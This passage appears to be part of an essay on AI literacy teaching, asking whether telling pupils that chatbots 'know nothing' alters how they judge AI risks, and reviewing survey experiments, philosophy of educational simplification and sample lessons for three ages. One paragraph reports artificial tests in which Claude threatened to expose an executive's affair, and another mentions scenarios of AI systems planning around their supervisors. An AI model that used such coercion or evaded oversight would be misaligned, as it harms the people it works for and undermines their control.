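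## Does the way AI is described change how people judge its risks?

Teachers who tell a class that chatbots know nothing hope that the pupils will check the answers. But pupils might also conclude that a program which knows nothing can't talk anyone into anything, help a criminal or get out of control, and so dismiss serious dangers. Donovan's genetics lessons are a reason to take this possibility seriously, since his pupils drew conclusions about intelligence from a text about blood and lungs. Telling pupils that chatbots know nothing could also have both effects, because they mostly concern different dangers.

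### Which dangers require a model to know anything?

The danger teachers usually have in mind is that a model will give false answers. How often it does depends on whether it has stored the relevant facts or can look them up, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by knowing. But a pupil about to copy a date into her essay needs a rough idea of how often chatbots get such dates wrong, not a theory of belief or justification.

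Emotional dependence is mostly about what the user feels. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions several incidents in which people took extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a language model, and suggests that many users may "really *mean it*" when they attribute mental states to AI. For these users, the important belief is about the AI's feelings. A lonely 14-year-old could accept that her companion app knows nothing about geography and still believe that it misses her. Telling her that it doesn't may not help much, even if she accepts it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none.

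Persuasion requires only words that change someone's mind, so a radio jingle can sell soap even though the radio knows nothing about soap. People can also misuse a model as long as its output works for their purpose. If a swindler asks a model for a hundred convincing letters from a bank, the victims lose the same amount of money whether or not the model knows what a bank is.

People can lose control of very simple programs, including ones that know nothing by anyone's standards. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had planned and clogged thousands of computers. The scenarios that worry researchers today involve systems that plan around the people supervising them. To do that, a system would need to have and use accurate information about those people, and researchers can test for that capability without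 deciding whether it amounts to knowledge. Someone who thinks, like Goddu and colleagues, that models have no aims of their own has a reason to doubt some of these scenarios. A teacher who finds that reason convincing should give it instead of saying that models know nothing.

None of the five dangers therefore depends on whether a model knows anything in a philosopher's sense. What matters is how a pupil interprets the sentence. If she takes "it knows nothing" to mean "it can't do much", it could affect her judgments like this:

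| Danger | What it depends on | Likely effect on the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | How often the model is wrong, and whether she checks | More careful |
| Emotional dependence | How she feels about the chatbot | Little change |
| Persuasion | Whether its words change minds | Less careful |
| Misuse | Whether its output works | Less careful |
| Loss of control | What it can do, and whether people can stop it | Less careful |

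A survey that asked only whether she trusts AI could miss all of this, because the changes might cancel out.

### Human-like verbs and neutral ones

Critics of phrases like "AI thinks" usually assume that these phrases change what people believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with American adults who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

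The researchers prepared two versions of each text. One used verbs associated with humans and presented AI as the one acting, as in "AI is crafting content". The other used plainer verbs and presented AI as a tool, as in "AI is being used to produce content". Half of these texts were about language models and half about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. A fifth group read three unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

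Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{the wording has no effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{the wording has some effect})}.$$

A value above 3 is moderate evidence that the wording has no effect, and a value above 10 is strong evidence. Between 1/3 and 3 the data are inconclusive. These were the results for some of the 13 outcomes:

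| Opinion about | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| Whether safety testing works | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |
| AI replacing human work | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |

Someone who starts out thinking that the wording is as likely as not to affect opinions about losing control of AI should, after seeing the combined result, put the chance of no effect at 88% (7.14/8.14). But the combined result depends more on the texts about recommendation systems, and few people worry about a film recommender escaping human control. For the texts about language models alone, the chance of no effect is 66% (1.94/2.94), so it is still an open question whether wording matters in the case most relevant to schools. The small difference that did appear was in the worrying direction.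 On a five-point scale, agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.41 among people who read the neutral text and by 0.29 among those who read the human-like one, though this gap could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.122$).

Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the statements were different the second time. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. The drop therefore doesn't show that the texts reassured anyone, but comparisons between the groups are still fair.

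The articles about dangers had clearer effects. They included an account of artificial tests in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors about his affair. After reading these articles, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and were less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 36.87). The result for loss of control was inconclusive, but a before-and-after comparison was nearly useless there because the statements had changed.

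Comparing the groups after the reading is more informative. All five started with average scores between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards, the average was 3.07 for people who read about dangers, 2.88 and 2.81 for the two groups who read about language models, and 2.44 and 2.49 for the two who read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues don't report a test of these differences, but the subject of a text seems to have mattered much more than its verbs. One of the articles on language models explained that nobody knows exactly how they work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways no one fully understands.

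Stone (2025) studied beliefs about minds, not risks, in the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*. The 529 participants rated ChatGPT's ability to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. Ratings were no different after a news story with human-like metaphors than after one with computational metaphors.

In one AILit Framework exercise, a class sorts phrases such as "AI thinks". These results suggest that correcting such phrases does little, at least in the short term, to change what people believe about AI's dangers. The results are weaker evidence about the claim that models know nothing, because the neutral text didn't deny that models know things, and its readers still learned that a new model had matched PhD students on difficult tests.

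"It knows nothing" is a claim about AI, not just a choice of verb, so it may work more like the articles about dangers, whose content changed opinions in one sitting. Other experiments also suggest that content matters. Risa Palm and colleagues, whom Hou and colleagues cite, found that reading about either AI's benefits or its risks could influence Americans' opinions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, described AI's effects on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. The positive description made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. If one message about electricity use can change people's views on regulation, a claim about what AI fundamentally is could plausibly do so too.

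### Five minutes on next-word prediction

The experiment closest to an actual lesson used short videos. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults in November 2024 to watch one of three videos or no video. One video explained how a language model predicts the next word, with an illustrated example. Another presented language models as tools for jobs like summarising text, and the third presented them as companions that might connect with people. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things and feeling tired.

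The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings of both thinking and emotion, even when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. Adults who watched the video on next-word prediction gave ratings that were not detectably different from those of adults who watched no video. This counts against the usual lesson plan, in which pupils learn about the mechanism and then conclude that nothing in it thinks or knows.

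The video did affect viewers' attitudes. People who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), and more confident that they could get one to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Participants who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities. An explanation can evidently make people more confident in their opinions without changing them, so a teacher might mistake students' greater confidence for learning.

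Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed behaviour. They showed 604 new participants eight difficult questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but it also mentioned a complete ban on diving there. Overall, people gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched.

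The video on next-word prediction helped with contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% among all participants. This is better than general suspicion, because they relied less on inconsistent answers without relying less on consistent ones. But a consistent answer can still be false. Chen and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, so they didn't test whether the video helped people notice such errors.

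The result only modestly supports teaching next-word prediction. It doesn't support adding that the model knows nothing, since the researchers don't mention that claim in their description of the video.

### When "machine" sounds like praise

Describing AI in machine-like language can make people less cautious about it, according to Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. People who object to human-like language often assume the reverse. In the study, 862 adults in Germany read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. The article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

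When the article stressed risk, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. When it stressed progress, the extra trust disappeared:

$$0.48 - 0.48 = 0.$$

The researchers attribute this to the "machine heuristic", a habit of assuming that machines are systematic and accurate. Their measurements fit this explanation. The machine-like wording strengthened the assumption, and people who held it more strongly trusted the chatbot more. The researchers suggest that readers worried about risk found the wording reassuring.

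Mechanical descriptions may not all increase trust, since "precise and objective" is a compliment and "it guesses a likely next word" isn't. But pupils who hear only that a chatbot is a machine, not a person, may think of a calculator, and calculators are almost always right. The AILit Framework's basic lesson that AI is a non-human tool therefore doesn't protect anyone from false answers unless the teacher adds that this tool makes things up.

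In a second experiment, 868 people chatted with a real chatbot. For half of them, it was called Kai, had a picture of a person and wrote warmly. For the others, it was called InfoBot, had a picture of a computer chip and wrote concisely. People who talked to Kai felt a stronger one-sided personal connection, by 0.54 points, but didn't trust it more or find it more credible. So the features that encourage attachment differ from those that encourage people to believe an answer. Teachers also can't change these features, because they are part of the product. A pupil who has been taught that chatbots have no feelings may still use one that a company has designed to seem fond of her.

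### Trusting a chatbot and fearing AI

The hopeful prediction assumes that people rely on a chatbot because they think it knows things. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) provide some support for this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries has the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and let them change their minds. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only about 62% of the time. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, including knowing, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

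People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 20 points higher took its advice roughly 6 percentage points more often. People who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often, perhaps because they expected something emotional to be less reliable about facts. Telling pupils that chatbots have no feelings might therefore not make them check facts more, and could even make them check less.

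This study is correlational, so it can't show that lowering someone's opinion of ChatGPT's knowledge would make them rely on it less. A lesson would also have to lower that opinion, and explaining next-word prediction didn't do so in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Telling people bluntly that it knows nothing might, but nobody in these studies tried that. Even if it worked, people would probably ignore some good advice as well as bad, as the Estonian students did after reading about ChatGPT's limits.

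*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) complicates the worrying prediction, which assumes that people who think less of AI also fear it less. In one of the paper's seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. Those with lower scores wanted to use it more. Ten fewer correct answers went with a rating about half a point higher on a five-point scale, from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its work unchanged.

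In another of the studies, which surveyed 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more interested in using it and also more afraid of its effect on humanity. They thought it less capable but more magical. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic explains their interest, because a person who doesn't understand how a program can write a love poem is more impressed when it does. If knowledge causes these differences, good lessons about AI might make pupils less eager to hand it their homework, less frightened of it and more likely to think it capable.

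That last part matters because a pupil who learns more about AI and a pupil who is taught that it knows nothing could form opposite opinions of what it can do. But the studies only compared people who already differed in knowledge, and such people differ in many other ways. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with whether they had used a language model, how much they trusted science and how far they favoured precaution over unrestricted innovation. A teacher's description of AI would be only one influence among several.

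People also don't always act on the attitudes they report. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported trusting it more but didn't take its advice more often. A pupil's answer to "How dangerous is AI?" is therefore only indirect evidence of what she would do if a chatbot asked for her bank details.

### From one session to years of schooling

Every experiment on descriptions of AI in this section tested adults in a single session. Schooling differs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Pupils hear a message many times, from someone who marks their work, and may have to repeat it in an exam. Most pupils also have less settled opinions than Hou and colleagues' participants, whose median age was 37 and 89% of whom had already used a chatbot. On the other hand, pupils use chatbots between lessons, and that experience can weaken a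 message. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who answered questions with Theta's help after watching the companion video attributed less thinking to language models than people who had only watched the video.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on forgetting. Suppose that each lesson shifts a pupil's opinion by $s$ points and that a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next lesson. Just after $n$ lessons the total shift is

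$$s\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = s\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r} \quad \text{for } r < 1.$$

A shift of 0.05 points per lesson would add up over 20 lessons to about 0.1 points if half of the accumulated shift survives from one lesson to the next, 0.44 if 90% survives, and a full point if pupils forget nothing. On a five-point scale, 0.1 hardly matters, but a full point is the difference between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Hou and colleagues couldn't have reliably detected a shift of 0.05 in the groups that read about language models, since even a gap of 0.12 was within the range of chance. Their results are therefore compatible with schooling having almost no effect, or a large one, on pupils' views of AI's dangers.

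Real opinions don't add up this neatly. A pupil may stop listening after the third repetition, or one alarming news story may outweigh a year of lessons. But researchers could measure the missing number, $r$, by asking the same people again a month later. Chen and colleagues say they didn't investigate how long the effects last or whether repeated messages add up, and Hou and colleagues also leave open whether gradual exposure has an effect.

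### How to test it in schools

A proper test would follow pupils from about age 11 to 16. Researchers would randomly assign whole schools rather than single classes, because pupils talk to each other and teachers would find it hard to keep different versions of a lesson separate. All the schools would teach how language models work, with the same examples and the same practice in checking answers. Teachers in one group would add that the models know nothing, those in a second group would add that the models store many facts but also make things up, and those in a third would add neither.

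Many schools already teach that language models know nothing, so researchers could recruit those schools and randomly choose which ones switch to the other versions. This would avoid asking teachers who think the claim is false to start teaching it.

The study should measure the five dangers separately. Pupils could sort true chatbot answers from false ones, which would show whether they can tell the difference or are just suspicious. They could also report how often they turn to a chatbot when they are upset, and judge messages that a chatbot wrote to persuade them. For misuse and loss of control, where nobody can mark an opinion right or wrong, researchers could ask pupils to predict which tasks a current model can do, then test the model on those tasks. A pupil who is sure that it can't write a convincing letter from a bank has underestimated a danger, whether or not she thinks models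 know anything. Models will improve during the study, but they will do so for all the groups, so the comparison stays fair.

Pupils who heard "it knows nothing" should underestimate what models can do more often than the others if the worrying prediction is right, and should be better at catching false answers if the hopeful one is. Both could happen, and schools would have to weigh one effect against the other. Researchers should test the pupils right after the lessons, a year later and at 16, since an effect that fades within a year matters much less.

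Such a trial would have to be large. To detect a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations with the usual 80% chance of success, each group needs about

$$\frac{15.7}{\delta^2}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

pupils, where $m$ is the number tested per school and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With 50 pupils per school and $\rho = 0.05$, a difference of 0.2 requires about 1,350 pupils in each group, from 27 or 28 schools. A difference of 0.1 requires four times as many. The smaller version, with three groups, is about four times the size of Donovan's trial with 1,063 pupils, and more pupils would have to join at the start because some will move away.

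Researchers could first run a much cheaper experiment. They would show Chen and colleagues' video on next-word prediction to two groups of adults or older pupils, add "so it doesn't know anything" for only one group, and ask both groups about the five dangers that day and again a month later.

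## What may a school simplify, and how could the lesson be worded?

Teachers have to say something about chatbots this term and can't wait five years for a trial that follows pupils from age 11 to 16. Whatever they say will leave things out, so they need a way to tell helpful simplifications from harmful ones. They also need to decide whether to present their answer as settled, since philosophers still disagree about what knowledge requires.

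### Falsehoods that help people understand

Scientists use falsehoods all the time. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, where $R$ is a constant. It describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, and there is no such gas. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the law is wrong by much less than 0.1%. At 500 times that pressure, nitrogen takes up about a third more room than the law predicts.

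The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls idealisations like this "felicitous falsehoods" in *True Enough* (2017). On her account, the ideal gas helps us understand real gases because it highlights features they share and leaves out whatever makes no difference to the question at hand. A review of *True Enough* gives the similar example of astronomers treating a planet as a point with mass but no size. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin argues that scientists should leave some things out, because too much information hides the pattern. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* gives a more modest reading of her view, in which the falsehoods are tools that don't provide understanding by themselves. On either reading, a falsehood is worth using only if it helps people see something true.

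"It predicts the next word" is enough to answer some questions. A pupil who wonders why a chatbot gave her friend a different answer needs to know only that the software picks each word partly at random. "It knows nothing" may teach pupils that a confident answer can be wrong, but it hides the more important fact that chatbots are far more reliable on some questions than on others. A pupil who believes that a chatbot knows neither the capital of France nor the birthday of a minor poet has no reason to be more careful about the birthday.

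Cohen and Stewart, a biologist and a mathematician, popularised the phrase "lies to children" in the 1990s for simplifications that help beginners. A typical one is "You can't take 3 from 2", which is true of apples, and a later teacher will introduce negative numbers. Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, distinguish two kinds of distortion in philosophy teaching. A caricature improves students' understanding of the subject, or at least doesn't harm it. A myth damages that understanding, even if it helps in another way, such as teaching a skill, and they argue that myths are never justified. By this standard, "It knows nothing" would be a myth even if it made pupils check more, because it would still damage their understanding of chatbots. A school that cares more about safety than about computer science might reasonably find this too strict.

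Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, is more permissive and defends some scientific falsehoods even when experts conceal that they are false. One of his examples is the ozone "hole". In the 1980s, scientists found that the ozone layer over the Antarctic had thinned, but there was no hole. A NASA image used one colour for each wide range of measurements, which made the thin area look like a gap with a clear edge. Anyone who took the picture literally had a false belief about ozone but also learned that their protection from ultraviolet rays was dangerously weak.

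Lepoutre permits such falsehoods only if people can expect to gain more knowledge from them than they lose, and only if the truth wouldn't work as well. He thinks this is most likely when a subject is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and others are spreading confusion. Much of this applies to chatbots. Many adults picture a chatbot as a database, and companies design some chatbots to seem like friends. But the truth would work here, because "It makes things up and sounds just as sure" gives a clearer warning than "It knows nothing" and takes only a few seconds longer to say.

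Teachers can also avoid deception by telling pupils that they are simplifying. Lepoutre points out that many science teachers already do this, and that pupils may come to expect that school theories aren't strictly true. For example, a teacher could say, "It predicts the next word, and that's only part of the story." It is harder to add such a warning to "It knows nothing", because "nothing" leaves no exceptions to teach later. Lepoutre also accepts that people may lose trust in experts who deceive them, though he thinks they may be more forgiving if the aim was to help them understand. "It knows nothing" carries this risk because a pupil can use a phone to show that it is wrong.

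### When may a teacher treat a question as settled?

In 2008, the philosopher Michael Hand proposed an influential rule, the epistemic criterion, for when to teach a claim directively, which means trying to persuade pupils that it is true or false. Teachers should do this when people know whether the claim is true. If nobody knows but the claim is a serious possibility, they should help pupils understand it without trying to persuade them. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) explains and partly defends this rule.

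Tillson reads Hand as making two arguments. The first is that if teachers stay neutral on questions the evidence settles, pupils will conclude that evidence doesn't matter. The second is that teachers who persuade pupils of something the evidence doesn't settle must have used something other than reasons. Tillson rejects both. Pupils may think that a teacher who withholds an answer wants them to work it out. And a teacher can give honest reasons for a view that other reasonable people reject. For example, she could defend the strong no-knowledge claim with Goddu and colleagues' argument that only agents with aims of their own can know anything. She wouldn't be indoctrinating anyone, but Tillson still thinks teachers shouldn't try to make pupils believe one side of such a dispute.

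Tillson defends the criterion for claims where a mistake can do serious harm. He imagines a heavy smoker whose doctor tells him that he has lung cancer and that smoking probably caused it. When the man protests that nobody told him about the risk, the doctor replies, "you never asked". The doctor has clearly failed him, so some facts are important enough that people who know them have a duty to pass them on. In *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), Tillson adds that it may be enough for specialists to know other facts. It matters that physicists know that nothing can exceed the speed of light, but most people can live well without knowing it.

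"Chatbots sometimes invent facts and present them with confidence" is like the claim about smoking, because it is true and well supported, and a pupil who doesn't know it could get hurt. The question of whether a chatbot's correct answers amount to knowledge is more like the speed of light. Philosophers and AI researchers should try to get it right, but a pupil can use a chatbot safely without an opinion on it.

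Applying Hand's criterion requires separating the versions of the no-knowledge claim. The strong form depends on a disputed theory of knowledge and isn't known to be true, so teachers may discuss it but shouldn't teach it as fact. They should correct the claim that models can't distinguish fact from fiction at all, because experiments have shown it to be false. The weak form, that models lack human-like understanding, is safe to teach if it means that models learn and fail differently from people, but if it means that they understand nothing, it is as disputed as the strong form.

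A lesson can take a side even when the teacher means it to be neutral. Tillson points out that teachers also direct pupils by marking an answer wrong, nodding at one opinion or raising an eyebrow at another. If pupils sort phrases such as "AI understands" into misleading and acceptable ones, and the teacher has an answer key, she is teaching one side.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, two of Hand's critics, think that teachers should sometimes treat a question as open because it is a live political issue, even if philosophers consider one side much stronger. In their example, a state is about to vote on a "defense of marriage" amendment, and a teacher who announced the right answer wouldn't prepare pupils for political life. Tillson replies that a teacher who thinks there is a right answer can still let pupils argue about it. Hess and McAvoy's approach suits questions like whether companies should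 be allowed to offer companion apps to children, but it is less useful for whether a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, because that isn't a political issue.

Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers give what they think is the most reasonable view and their reasons, then ask pupils to consider "why we might be wrong". This would work well for a teacher who believes that models know nothing, as long as she doesn't mark pupils down for disagreeing. Maughn Gregory wants teachers to concentrate on how people form and test beliefs. In *Teaching Controversial Issues* (2019), Sætra thinks that looking for one criterion is a mistake and that teachers should decide case by case. Hand replies to his critics in *Revisited* (2025) and rejects an objection he calls the "value worry".

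Adam Laats and Harvey Siegel suggest that science lessons should aim for pupils to understand theories, not to believe them. Tillson objects that a pupil who sees why evolution is the best theory, and who follows good reasons, will end up believing it. His objection is convincing for evolution because the evidence is so one-sided, but much less convincing for the claim that models know nothing. Pupils could therefore learn to explain the arguments on each side of that claim without having to accept either side.

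### The case for keeping the simple claim

A primary school teacher may have half an hour a year to teach about chatbots. Her pupils will forget most of what she says, but they might remember "It knows nothing". They probably won't take it literally. When someone says that Dave "knows nothing about cars", everyone understands that he knows a little. Trusting a chatbot too much also seems more dangerous than trusting it too little. A pupil who checks a correct answer loses a minute, whereas one who follows bad advice about medicine could end up in hospital. And if the sentence stops even a few lonely children from treating an app as their best friend, a philosophical objection to the word "knows" may seem petty.

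Much of this is right, and it is a good argument for a short, blunt warning, but not for the warning that language models know nothing. If a teacher has time for only one sentence, she could say, "It can be right a hundred times and then make something up in the same voice." A pupil who hears this won't feel cheated when the chatbot gets her next ten questions right, because her teacher told her to expect it.

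People understand the remark about Dave because they know roughly what someone who knows nothing about cars can do. Children don't have that background for chatbots, and a teacher's loose remark may later be marked as the right answer on a test. The danger of bad medical advice is a reason to check important answers, but pupils can also lose something by dismissing correct ones. There is no evidence yet that telling them "It knows nothing" improves how they check answers.

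The AILit Framework has a better exercise for addressing attachment to chatbots, which has little to do with what a chatbot knows. Pupils search screenshots of chatbots and apps for features that a company may have designed to keep people using them, such as "streak" counts, character names and replies that agree too readily. Pupils can learn to notice these features without deciding whether the app has a mind.

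### Four possible wordings

Nobody has compared the following wordings in an experiment, so the judgments about checking in this table are predictions from related studies.

| Wording | Accuracy | Likely effect on checking | Room for later learning | With new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It knows nothing and only predicts" | The first half is disputed, and the second leaves out a lot | More suspicion, but perhaps no better judgment | Poor: pupils have to unlearn it | Becomes harder to believe |
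| "It lacks human understanding" | Good if it means that models differ from people | Probably little | Good, if someone explains the differences | Good, mainly because it predicts so little |
| "It has learned a great deal from text, is sometimes wrong, and cannot always tell when" | Good, but leaves out training by reward | Gives a reason to check, but "a great deal" may increase trust | Good: each part can lead to another lesson | Good, though errors may become rarer |
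| No general claim, only experiments by pupils | Depends on the examples | Good practice, if pupils see both successes and errors | Very good | Very good: pupils test the current model |

The wording "It lacks human understanding" is the easiest to defend, because almost nothing a chatbot does could prove it wrong. But it is the least useful to a pupil, who still wouldn't know whether to trust a chatbot's answer about volcanoes.

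The wording "It has learned a great deal from text, is sometimes wrong, and cannot always tell when" gives her a better idea of what to expect. But "a great deal" could make pupils less careful, since Colombatto and colleagues found that people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly also took its advice more often. Teachers could reduce this risk by starting with the errors. The wording also leaves out training by reward, but pupils can learn about that when they are older without having to unlearn anything.

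Letting pupils experiment without making any general claim is close to what Gregory recommends. It also fits the argument of *How to Justify Teaching False Science* that science lessons should aim less at a stock of facts than at an understanding of how science works. But experiments can mislead a class that asks too few questions. If a chatbot gets a proportion $q$ of a certain kind of question wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that $n$ questions reveal no error at all is

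$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, a class that asks ten questions has a 60% chance of seeing only correct answers, and a class that asks 30 still has a 21% chance. Pupils might then conclude that the chatbot is always right. A teacher who shows only a ridiculous map gives the opposite impression. Teachers therefore need to choose some of the examples in advance and say something general about them. Combining the experiments with the longer wording seems best.

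### One lesson at three ages

The same lesson can work for 8-, 12- and 16-year-olds. Pupils first give a chatbot a problem they have just invented, so the answer can't have been in its training data. Then they ask about something they know well but that hardly anyone has written about, such as their own school. The teacher turns off web search and tries the questions beforehand. Current chatbots may reply "I don't know", which is worth showing too. The teacher should therefore save a real mistake in case none turns up in class.

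**Age 8.** The class invents an animal called a glimmock, which eats only yellow food and can't swim. Pip the glimmock is on an island in a pond, and the only banana is on the bank. The teacher types this in and asks what Pip's problem is. Then she asks who painted the mural in the school hall, which the children know because they painted it. If the chatbot names a local artist, she has her confident error. She might say:

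> "We made up glimmocks this morning, and the chatbot still worked out Pip's problem. Then it told us who painted our mural, and it was wrong. Did it sound less sure the second time? A chatbot has learned a lot from things people have written. Sometimes it makes things up, and it doesn't always tell us when. So if something matters, we check it."

She can deal with attachment separately: "A company made it sound friendly. It isn't a person, and it can't look after you. If you're upset, come and talk to a grown-up you trust."

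This doesn't require the teacher to say whether the chatbot knows the answer about Pip. If a child asks, she can say, "It got that one right. People disagree about whether that's the same as knowing, and you can think about it too."

**At age 12,** pupils invent an island with six towns, describe the roads and their lengths in words, and ask a chatbot for the shortest route between two of the towns. They also work out the route on paper. Then they ask the chatbot what year their school's gym opened. They ask each question in five new conversations, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The route will probably be the same every time, but the year may change if the chatbot is guessing.

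Pupils shouldn't conclude that an answer is true just because it stays the same. If a chatbot picks its favourite wrong year 40% of the time, five separate conversations will all give that year about 1% of the time, since $0.4^5 \approx 0.01$. With a favourite that comes up 80% of the time, the figure is 33%. A popular myth could come back in every conversation. Asking a different chatbot isn't a reliable check either, because, as Ross (2026), in *What Should Students Understand About How AI Thinks?*, warns, several chatbots may give similar responses. The teacher might say:

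> "First, developers trained the model to predict the next word in billions of sentences. Then they rewarded it for answers that people liked or that passed a test. Suppose a lucky guess earns a point and 'I don't know' earns nothing. What would you learn to do? If you ask the same question again and the answer changes, that's a warning, but even if it stays the same, you still need to check it against a source that isn't a chatbot."

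**Age 16.** Pupils write 60 questions, some that need reasoning about invented rules and some about local history, and write down the correct answers first. They ask the chatbot for an answer to each question and how confident it is, then compare its confidence with its results. Suppose it gives 20 answers with 90% confidence and gets 15 right. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of getting 15 or fewer right would be

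$$\sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{20-k} \approx 0.04.$$

This is some evidence that the chatbot was overconfident, though only about these questions. The class can also check whether most of its mistakes were about local history, which would be much more useful than an overall score. Then the teacher can raise the philosophical question openly:

> "Does it know the answers it got right? That depends on what you think knowing takes. Some philosophers think being able to answer reliably is enough, while others think you need beliefs, or aims of your own. I think it knows some of them, but plenty of people who have studied this disagree with me. You can get full marks for either answer if you give good reasons."

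A teacher who thinks models know nothing could use the same lesson and change only the sentence about her own view. Under Hand's criterion, she may tell pupils what she thinks, provided she isn't trying to make them agree. The mistake about local history isn't a matter of opinion, so she can mark a pupil wrong for accepting it.

### An educator in favour and an objector

Ross, who trains teachers in project-based learning, already recommends something close to this. He wants students to understand that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another, that an unfamiliar solution may be correct but still needs checking, and that they should update their expectations as models change. He compares a model's unplanned abilities to those of a sixth-grader who was taught grammar and vocabulary but not poetry, and who starts writing poems after reading a lot. This is a much better picture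 of training than a phone's autocomplete, because it makes abilities that nobody taught directly less surprising.

His vocabulary is riskier. He deliberately uses "thinking" and "mind" as shorthand for how AI processes information, and calls AI an "alien mind". He hopes this will stop students from assuming that AI reasons just as people do, and it might. But a 12-year-old who hears about an alien mind in her phone may not realise that the phrase is shorthand, and the lesson about the island works just as well without it.

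In *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, Hendrick objects to making AI literacy a subject at all. He thinks it is vague, keeps changing, and takes time from real subjects. He also thinks its technical parts already belong to mathematics, statistics and computer science, and that critical thinking depends on knowing about the topic. The last point is a strong argument against a course that tells pupils to "evaluate AI outputs" in general. The eight-year-olds can catch the mistake about the mural only because they know who painted it, and they would probably miss an equally bad mistake about the Ming dynasty.

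But Hendrick also wants pupils to recognise "the difference between statistical pattern matching and genuine understanding", as if it were clear which of the two a chatbot does. By his own argument, pupils need to know quite a lot about how models work to recognise this difference, and a slogan won't teach them that.

His objection is a reason to move the lesson into other subjects. The AILit Framework has some suitable exercises. In one, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. In another, they check AI recommendations for restaurants in their home town against other sources, then use their own experience to decide whether a visitor would like the restaurants. Older pupils compare AI accounts of a historical event with reliable sources and argue for the account they would put in a report. A history teacher could run that last exercise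 while teaching the event, so it needn't take much time away from history.
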